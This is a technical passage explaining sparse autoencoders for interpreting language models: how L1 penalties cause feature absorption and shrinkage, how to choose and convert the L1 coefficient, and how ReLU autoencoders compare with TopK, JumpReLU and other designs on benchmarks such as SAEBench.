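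### What an exact count would change

Replacing L1 with an exact count of active latents would remove the reward for partial absorption but not for complete absorption. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy models, the parent's strength varied, and its latent fired weakly instead of switching off. With both features at strength 1, the activations were 1.27 and 0.22. The L1 norm was 1.49 instead of 2, but L0 was still 2, so a count would not have favoured this code over the correct one. L1 can also favour a column that lies between two features even when the number of active latents stays the same.

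However, complete absorption occurs without an L1 penalty. The Gemma Scope SAEs in the spelling experiments use a JumpReLU and a penalty on L0 itself. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the highest activations across a batch so that k latents are active per input on average. They set k = 2, but an average of 2.14 features were present per input. Silencing the parent latent whenever the child feature was present would lower the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is below k. A larger k might have removed the pressure toward absorption in this example.

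A 2026 calculation shows that a count can also favour dropping the children. Suppose k children are active, and each adds its own perpendicular vector of length α to a shared parent direction. If each active latent costs λ, representing all the children costs kλ, while representing only the parent costs λ plus a squared error of kα². The two are equal at

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

which is the boundary given in *HiPACE* (2026). Above it, the cheaper code keeps only the shared direction. (*HiPACE* calls this absorption too, although here the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear.)

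Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and found that the ReLU SAE had the worst absorption scores, which suggests that moving away from the standard ReLU and L1 reduces absorption somewhat. The ReLU SAE's scores may be partly due to L1 rewarding partial absorption, but the designs also differ in other ways. Absorption increased with dictionary size in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. Allowing more active latents reduced absorption.

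Removing the L1 penalty could even make hedging worse. In the single-latent example, a penalty on the number of active latents would be the same for the pure and the mixed latent, so it would not discourage mixing. On real activations, BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than L1 SAEs, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages mixing positively correlated features.

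## Choosing the L1 coefficient

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. A high λ encourages merged and absorbed features, while a low λ leaves too many latents active to interpret. No formula gives the best value, so researchers usually train several SAEs with different coefficients and compare them.

### From a dense code to silence

At λ = 0, the loss contains only the reconstruction error, so training does not favour sparse codes and the resulting code is usually dense. Cunningham and colleagues tested such an SAE on Pythia-410M, alongside SAEs trained with a penalty and principal component analysis (PCA). While the model read a sentence about two people, they replaced some latents' activations with those from a version of the sentence with one name changed. The SAEs trained with a penalty needed fewer replacements than PCA to bring the model's predictions equally close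 to those for the other sentence. The SAE with λ = 0 had no such advantage over PCA.

At the other extreme, a large enough λ makes every latent inactive. When all activations are zero, slightly raising latent i's activation changes the loss at a rate of λ − 2d_i·(x − b_d). If λ is at least twice the largest dot product d_i·(x − b_d), activating any latent raises the loss, so by convexity the all-zero code is optimal for that dictionary. In the three-latent example, the largest dot product is 2, so the optimal code is all zeros at λ = 4.

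We can see what happens in between with three perpendicular features of strengths 2, 1 and 0.3:

| λ | Best code | L0 | Squared error | Part due to shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 0.3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 3.34 | 2.25 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 5.09 | 0 |

Plotting error against L0 for a series of coefficients traces the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. At λ = 1, most of the error comes from shrinkage and only 0.09 from the missing feature, so an L1 SAE can have a poor frontier even when it picks sensible latents.

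Anthropic published a sweep of this kind in April 2024, using 131,072 latents on two small models:

| Activations | λ | L0 | L1 norm | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
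| | 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

An extra unit of activation lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Between the best SAEs for λ = 5 and λ = 10, the squared error must therefore change by 5 to 10 for each unit of L1 norm. We can check this on the one-layer model if we assume that its MLP has 512 neurons and that the normalised error is a fraction of the inputs' mean squared length, which is about 512 after Anthropic's scaling. The squared error then changes by about 7.5 per unit of L1 norm between λ = 5 and λ = 10, and by about 3.2 between λ = 2 and λ = 5, both within the predicted ranges.

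The same reasoning shows that raising λ can't increase the L1 norm of the best SAE or reduce its error, but there is no such guarantee for L0. Anthropic found that training twice as long with half as many latents sometimes changed the error and the L1 norm by less than 1 per cent but lowered L0 by 30 per cent.

### Converting a coefficient

A reported L1 coefficient means little unless we know the norms of the input vectors and whether the code sums or averages the squared error over their d dimensions. The sum is d times the average.

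Suppose we multiply every activation vector by s. An SAE with the same dictionary and feature activations s times as large has a squared error s² times as large, but its L1 norm is only s times as large. To keep the two terms in proportion, we have to multiply λ by s.

As an example, take Anthropic's default of λ = 5, which applies to a summed error and inputs with an average length of √d. For d = 512, that length is about 22.6. The equivalent coefficients are:

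| Average input length | Summed error | Averaged error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.00043 |
| 22.6 | 5 | 0.0098 |
| 60 | 13.3 | 0.026 |

All six coefficients produce the same SAE up to the scale of its activations, although the largest is about 30,000 times the smallest.

Mistakes are easy because some papers still sum the squared error over the input's entries while others average it. *LaPrune* (2026), for instance, divides the squared error by 512, the number of entries in the input. Chaudhry and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.05 for ordinary L1 SAEs on Pythia-70M, which also has d = 512. If those SAEs used half the summed squared error, as in the formula for their new method, the range corresponds to λ = 0.001 to 0.1. If the code averaged the error before halving it, the range corresponds to λ of about 0.5 to 51.

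Even within one model, using the same λ at every layer without rescaling the inputs can give an L0 of around 10 in some layers and around 100 in others. This is partly because some layers have longer input vectors, which makes the fixed threshold of λ/2 lower relative to their features. However, layers with input vectors of similar length can still differ in L0.

Anthropic rescales activations so that λ has the same meaning for transformers of different sizes. This works if a wider model has proportionally more active features of about the same strength. If the number of active features stayed the same, each would be stronger in the wider model, and λ would have to grow with the square root of the width.

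Even with rescaled activations, the same L1 coefficient can produce different L0 values. In Anthropic's sweep, λ = 5 gave an L0 between 33 and 70, depending on the activations. Cunningham and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.00086 for the residual stream in their main comparison, but 0.00032 for MLP layers.

### How researchers chose a value

Cunningham and colleagues looked for a sharp bend in the frontier, beyond which extra latents would stop helping much, but consistently found a smooth trade-off with no "bump" or "knee". They read this as some evidence that there isn't a single correct way to decompose activations sparsely, though they noted that confirming it would take many more experiments.

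It is weak evidence, because a single correct dictionary can also produce a smooth curve. Suppose a model has perpendicular features, five active on average, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. An SAE with exactly the right dictionary and the best L1 code has

L0 = 5(1 − λ/2)

and the unexplained share of the inputs' squared length is

3(λ/2)² − 2(λ/2)³

At λ = 0.2, L0 is 4.5 and the unexplained share is 3 per cent. At λ = 0.5 they are 3.75 and 16 per cent, and at λ = 1 they are 2.5 and 50 per cent. The unexplained share levels off gradually as L0 approaches 5, so the plot has no knee there, even though this model has one correct decomposition.

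Bricken and colleagues first tried to choose between SAEs with a measure from information theory, reasoning that the best decomposition might minimise the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data. But this total did not generally track how interpretable or sparse the latents were. An SAE with hundreds of active latents and a low error could score better than a much sparser one with a higher error.

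They relied instead on inspecting latents by hand, reconstruction loss, toy models with known features, and the number and density of live latents. Density was extremely useful, but they did not fully understand what a good distribution of densities looks like. Inspection could also mislead them, since some latents that seemed meaningless at first made sense after a closer look.

Researchers can't choose λ by minimizing the training loss, because lowering λ reduces the loss of any SAE with active latents. Anthropic selected the coefficients that gave the most useful features for later analysis, then used the loss at λ = 5 to compare other settings, such as the number of latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used λ = 5 for all three of its SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. Each had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. Anthropic found that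 SAEs with a low loss at this coefficient tended to have interpretable latents, but had little confidence that 5 was the best value.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which adds sparsity penalties to TopK autoencoders, uses a more explicit rule. For each combination of dataset, model and k, it selects the coefficient with the highest monosemanticity score among those that make reconstruction no worse than it is without the penalty. This rule is easy to repeat, but it only works if the score measures what the user wants.

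### Is there a right sparsity?

These methods treat λ as a choice of how much detail to keep. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. The forum post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* makes the stronger claim that the only valid L0 is the true average number of features active in the data.

Their smallest experiment had five perpendicular features, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started a second SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when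 the others were present, those latents took on a negative part of it. Mixing features lowers the squared error, as it does in feature hedging, but here the SAE has too few active latents rather than too few latents in total.

In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with the correct dictionary, also limited to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE's features were badly mixed, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. So below the true L0, a wrong dictionary can score better on the frontier than the right one. *SynthSAEBench* also found on synthetic data that the design with the best reconstruction did not have the best features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, too high an L0 also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 affected all of them.

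They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the squared error if some inputs have more active features than the SAE allows. The proof requires only that features sometimes occur together. In their experiments, though, mixing disappeared when the features were uncorrelated. This is probably because the SAE in the proof has no biases, while a trained SAE can use its decoder bias to supply the average amount of a missing feature. Mixing would then reduce the error further only if the features were correlated.

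Since nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, the researchers propose a diagnostic that needs only the decoder. It is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder columns. If many columns contain some of the same extra feature, they become more similar. For example, if every column has a cosine of 0.3 with that feature and the columns are otherwise perpendicular, every pair has a cosine of 0.09. Pairs of random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.035. In the 50-feature test, this measure was lowest at the true L0.

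They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers restricted to a few latents also performed best near that L0. Most public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that many of these SAEs are too sparse for these tasks.

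The evidence for a single correct L0 is weaker. On layer 5 of Gemma, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding an exact optimum. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. The right value also depends on the dictionary size. When they gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features.

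The argument also assumes that the model has a definite set of linear features. Bricken and colleagues considered that the "correct number of features" might not be well defined. They discuss the many latents for "the" in different subjects, such as physics. If the model represents "the" and "physics" separately, the L1 penalty may be making the SAE too sparse by favoring a single latent for the combination. But the model may have a separate feature for "the" in physics, because that allows sharper predictions of the next word. We can't count the active features without knowing which is true.

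Users can want different levels of sparsity for different purposes. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses SAE latents to estimate causal effects while adjusting for confounding factors found in text. Sparser SAEs generally gave more accurate estimates, but denser ones gave better coverage, meaning that the stated uncertainty ranges contained the true effect more often. The paper suggests setting the sparsity according to which metric matters most.

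A range of λ values is probably usable, but there is a real danger in setting λ so high that the SAE becomes too sparse. It is uncertain how far this danger applies to L1 SAEs, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. An L1 SAE has no fixed budget of active latents, but it does drop features weaker than λ/2, and latents for correlated features could absorb part of a dropped feature.

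### Raising λ during training

An experiment with the same toy model suggests that it is better to reach the chosen sparsity by starting too dense than too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2, and moved both steadily to the true L0 of 11 over the first 25,000 of 30,000 steps. The SAE that started too dense learned the correct features, while the other still had many wrong ones at the end of training.

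There is reason to start with a weak L1 penalty and strengthen it during training. Anthropic's 2024 recipe increases the coefficient λ linearly from 0 to its final value over the first 5 per cent of training, or 10,000 of the suggested 200,000 steps. The recipe does not explain this warm-up, but the likely reason is that a full penalty from the start would kill more latents. *Beyond the Hard Budget* omits its extra penalty for the first 10 of 50 passes over the data so that the autoencoder can first learn a useful reconstruction.

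A longer warm-up gives the SAE less time to adapt to the final penalty, so it isn't necessarily better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the coefficient over only the first 100 million of 1 billion tokens for their JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma, to keep the penalty constant for most of training.

### A worked selection

The following numbers are invented. Suppose we train five SAEs with 16,384 latents on a residual stream with d = 512, scale the inputs to an average length of 22.6 and sum the squared error. Deleting the activations raises the model's prediction loss by 6.

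| λ | L0 | Variance unexplained | Loss recovered | Added prediction loss | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.09 | 1% |
| 2 | 140 | 0.09 | 97% | 0.18 | 2% |
| 4 | 62 | 0.15 | 94% | 0.36 | 4% |
| 8 | 24 | 0.25 | 87% | 0.78 | 19% |
| 16 | 7 | 0.43 | 68% | 1.92 | 55% |

We can reject λ = 16 because more than half of its latents are dead and it badly damages the model's predictions. At λ = 8, nearly a fifth of the dictionary is dead, and the added loss is more than twice that at λ = 4. This difference looks small in the percentages for loss recovered because they are measured against deleting the whole residual stream, which is a very weak baseline.

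Going from λ = 8 to λ = 4 adds 38 active latents and reduces the added loss by 0.42, or about 0.011 per latent. The reduction per additional latent falls to about 0.0023 for the step to λ = 2 and about 0.0005 for the step to λ = 1, with no obvious stopping point. If we want to read the list of active latents on each token, the 310 at λ = 1 are too many, which leaves λ = 2 and λ = 4.

To decide between them, we take 50 random live latents from each SAE and rate how easy they are to understand, without knowing which SAE they came from. We also compare the density histograms and the average cosine between decoder columns. If the λ = 4 latents are clearly easier to understand and their decoder columns are no more similar, the shorter list is worth the extra prediction loss. If the ratings are about equal, λ = 2 is the safer choice because it reconstructs more of the activations, shrinks an isolated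 latent by 1 instead of 2, and is less likely to mix correlated features.

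## The ReLU autoencoder measured against later designs

The L1 autoencoder preserved much of the information a language model needs to make its predictions, but the predictions became noticeably worse. On Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues measured a rise in perplexity from 25 to 40, which is an increase of ln(40/25), or about 0.47, in the average prediction loss. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary recovered 94.5 per cent of the loss added by deleting their model's MLP. The design also worked on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million latents, although nearly two thirds of the latents in the largest autoencoder were dead.

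Later designs reconstruct activations better with the same number of active latents. It is less clear how much this helps people understand or change a model.

### How TopK and JumpReLU control sparsity

A TopK autoencoder keeps the k highest activations and has no L1 penalty to shrink them. The researcher sets L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable λ, but every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated its content.

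A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent a learned threshold θ. The encoder computes a value for the latent, keeps it unchanged if it is above θ, and otherwise sets it to zero. The loss is the squared error plus λ times L0, so it penalizes strong and weak activations equally.

θ is hard to train because moving it slightly usually changes nothing on a given input. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by looking at the average over many inputs. Raising θ a little switches off the few activations just above it. Switching off each one lowers the penalty by λ but makes the reconstruction worse. For an isolated latent with a column of length one, switching off an activation of θ adds θ² to the squared error, so the threshold settles where θ² = λ, the same cutoff of √λ that an exact count of active latents would give. In training, they estimate this balance from inputs whose scores fall within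 a narrow window around θ.

### Reconstruction at equal L0

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compares TopK with the ReLU design of Bricken and colleagues on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4. With 32,768 latents, TopK traded off sparsity and reconstruction better than ReLU and about as well as the Gated SAE. At an L0 of 128, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

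TopK's advantage over ReLU was greater when measured by the language model's predictions than by squared error. On GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 128, TopK reconstructions harmed the predictions less than ReLU reconstructions with the same squared error. The two designs' errors must therefore differ in more than size.

TopK still loses a lot of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of its computing power, even though the reconstruction recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss added by deleting those activations. Their fitted formula for the reconstruction error on GPT-4 also includes a term that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. With 128 active latents, that term alone leaves about 18 per cent of the variance unexplained.

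Some of the ReLU design's disadvantage comes from weak activations, which we can remove after training by keeping only the k highest, or only those above a fixed threshold. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a low λ and then trimming its activations this way was sometimes better than training with a λ high enough to reach the same L0. Anyone who has a ReLU autoencoder with too many active latents can try this before retraining.

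In June 2024, Anthropic confirmed that both TopK and Gated SAEs reconstructed activations much better than its L1 autoencoders at equal L0. The two newer designs performed similarly. Anthropic had put more work into tuning the L1 version, so poor tuning of the baseline is an unlikely explanation. The designs also differed in how often their latents fired:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents active on more than 1% of tokens | Latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens |
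|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

The 360 latents in the last column would account for only about 16 of the L1 autoencoder's 38 active latents on an average token, even if the 13 most common fired on every token. More than half of the latents active on an average token must therefore each fire on no more than one token in a thousand. The Gated SAE has almost the same L0 but many more latents of medium density.

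*Jumping Ahead* is the main source for JumpReLU's performance, but it doesn't include a plain ReLU autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently reconstructed better than Gated and at least as well as TopK. The same team had already found that Gated SAEs beat the L1 baseline on other models, so JumpReLU very probably beats it too. The two results can't be combined to estimate the size of that lead, because the models and training recipes differ.

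### Whether the latents are easier to understand

A better reconstruction could come with latents that are harder to interpret, as happened in Anthropic's first experiments with the tanh penalty. In its June tests, Anthropic therefore rated 100 latents from the different designs without knowing which design each came from. The raters scored how consistently each latent fired and how complex its concept was, and found no discernible difference between the designs. The test excluded the weakest activations, where the designs differ most, because they would have revealed which latents came from the newer designs.

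An automated test was slightly more favourable to the newer designs. A language model described 200 to 250 latents from each of four autoencoders and predicted their activations from the descriptions. A Gated SAE and a TopK SAE with k = 20 scored as well as an L1 autoencoder that had a lower L0 and a far larger squared error. This suggests that the better reconstruction didn't reduce interpretability. However, dozens of latents in the TopK SAE with k = 100 fired on more than a tenth of all tokens, and most of them seemed uninterpretable.

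Two months later, Anthropic published two more demanding tests, which it ran with about 260,000 latents on a medium-sized model. In the first, Claude 3 Haiku saw texts that activated a latent, then two sentences that differed in a single concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The latent fired on only one of the two sentences, and Haiku had to say which. A latent that fires on a description of one flower but not another would score badly on this test, even if "flowers" seemed a good label for its strongest examples. In the second test, Haiku saw examples for two latents and had to decide which of them a new text was more likely to activate.

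The newer variants beat the L1 autoencoder on these tests and scored about the same as one another. Frequent latents were also no longer a problem with the tanh penalty, since they were about as numerous and as interpretable as in the other variants. Anthropic's best guess was that this improvement came from its April 2024 training recipe.

Two of Anthropic's choices call for caution about how far the L1 design fell behind. Anthropic selected tests whose scores improved as the training loss of L1 autoencoders fell, assuming that a lower loss meant better latents. It also compared the designs at equal squared error. Shrinkage adds to an L1 autoencoder's error, so the L1 autoencoder needs a lower λ, and therefore more active latents, to match the others. Those extra active latents may account for some of its lower scores. The comparison is fair for someone who needs a given level of accuracy,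 but it doesn't show that L1 latents are worse at equal L0.

### Results on practical tasks

*SAEBench* is the broadest comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder had roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Their L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. The ReLU version followed Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, which should make it a stronger baseline than the 2023 original.

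For the widest autoencoders on Gemma, the ReLU design had these results:

| Measure | What it tests | ReLU's result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model's predictions when it uses the reconstruction | Worst |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent stays on when a specific one fires | Behind all six others |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as its language | Behind all six others |
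| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Making a classifier of professions stop relying on gender by zeroing a few latents | Behind all six others |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Damaging the classifier for one category, but not the others, by zeroing a few latents | Behind all six others |
| Unlearning | Removing knowledge of dangerous biology while keeping other knowledge | Comparable |
| Sparse probing | Detecting a concept with a single latent | Best, at an L0 above 200 |

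The ReLU autoencoder lost on five measures, which did not include the eighth, automated interpretability. Its one win was at a higher L0 than most researchers use, and all the designs had similar probing scores.

Below an L0 of 100, the designs differed clearly in loss recovered, with BatchTopK first, then TopK, and ReLU last. For denser codes, with an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the differences became small, but ReLU and p-annealing still lagged behind.

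The ReLU autoencoder reconstructed poorly and also did poorly on several tasks. Among the newer designs, however, reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of usefulness. The Matryoshka SAE had the best scores on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of L0, even though it reconstructed less well than TopK and BatchTopK. P-annealing consistently did better than the Gated SAE on absorption but worse on loss recovered.

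On a smaller language model, Pythia-160M, the pattern for reconstruction was similar, but the results on tasks with labelled concepts differed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that this model represented concepts such as professions too weakly for a good test.

### How reliable the benchmark is

A 2026 audit weakens two of the five results against ReLU. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the benchmark's tests five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. This shows how large a difference between two single runs has to be before it means anything:

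| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

TPP is so noisy that the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. In addition, when the tests zeroed 500 latents, scores on both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

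Chanin also tested SCR and TPP on synthetic data with 16,384 known features, using 35 trained autoencoders and one constructed to be perfect. With 10 latents zeroed, the perfect autoencoder scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. With 50 or more zeroed, autoencoders with better dictionaries tended to have lower SCR scores. TPP with 10 latents zeroed had almost no correlation with dictionary quality. Karvonen and colleagues mainly reported results with 20 latents zeroed and found similar trends from 5 to 50, but that consistency doesn't show that the measures are valid.

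Without these two measures, ReLU still does worse on loss recovered, absorption and RAVEL. The audit found that measures of reconstruction and the combined RAVEL score could distinguish even similar autoencoders, but it had no known features to check RAVEL against, and it didn't cover absorption. ReLU's better result on sparse probing is also uncertain, because a lead of less than 0.035 between two single runs could be chance.

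Chanin found that rankings from different measures were broadly similar for very different autoencoders (an average rank correlation of 0.44) but hardly similar for autoencoders that were alike (0.08). ReLU also trails the newer designs on several kinds of measure, so its low position is more believable than their exact order.

For some tasks, the choice of design may matter less than whether to use an autoencoder at all. Chanin cites experiments where ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations beat classifiers that used SAE latents, and where prompting steered a model better than SAEs did. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform SAEs on several of their benchmark's tasks.

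### How researchers use the ReLU design now

Anthropic's 2025 recipe and Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection both use JumpReLU, but the ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty remains a common reference point for new methods, as in the 2026 experiments of Yin and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues used the open-source library dictionary_learning to train ReLU and six other designs. The library makes ReLU easy to obtain and fair comparisons easier, but because it also contains the alternatives, simplicity is no longer much of a reason to choose ReLU.

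The ReLU design keeps some advantages in training. It does not need the second reconstruction used by the Gated SAE or the partial sorting of latents used by TopK. JumpReLU needs neither, but it adds two settings, the starting threshold and the width of the window for estimating the threshold's gradient.

Some researchers still choose the design for new uses. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas train a separate ReLU autoencoder on the queries of each attention head (one of the parallel units that look up earlier tokens) in one layer. In two of their three language models, each query has 128 entries and each autoencoder has 512 latents. To steer the model, they average the codes of example texts for each desired behaviour, then adjust the current code by gradient ascent until it is closer to the target average than to the others. They wanted a sparse code so that changing one behaviour would disturb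 others less.

They tested this reason by replacing the L1 penalty with a squared (L2) one. Both versions reached the target about equally well, but with the squared penalty the code moved up to 4.9 times as much relative to the behaviours they weren't trying to change. Shrinkage probably does little harm here because the current code and the target averages come from the same encoder, so a constant reduction in a latent's activation largely cancels out when the latent is active in both.

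The sparse code's benefit to the final output varied by task. In one task, the language model Qwen3-4B had to find a path through a grid that touched as few walls as possible. Steering succeeded on 15.2 per cent of grids with the autoencoder and 14.8 per cent with direct adjustment of the queries, a difference that could easily be chance with about 3,000 test grids. In another task, which steered the style of feedback on programming exercises, the autoencoder raised the success rate from 21.1 to 25.4 per cent according to one automated judge and from 21.3 to 27.1 per cent according to another. These results support using a sparse code for the feedback task, but a comparison with a squared penalty doesn't show whether TopK or JumpReLU would have worked better than L1.
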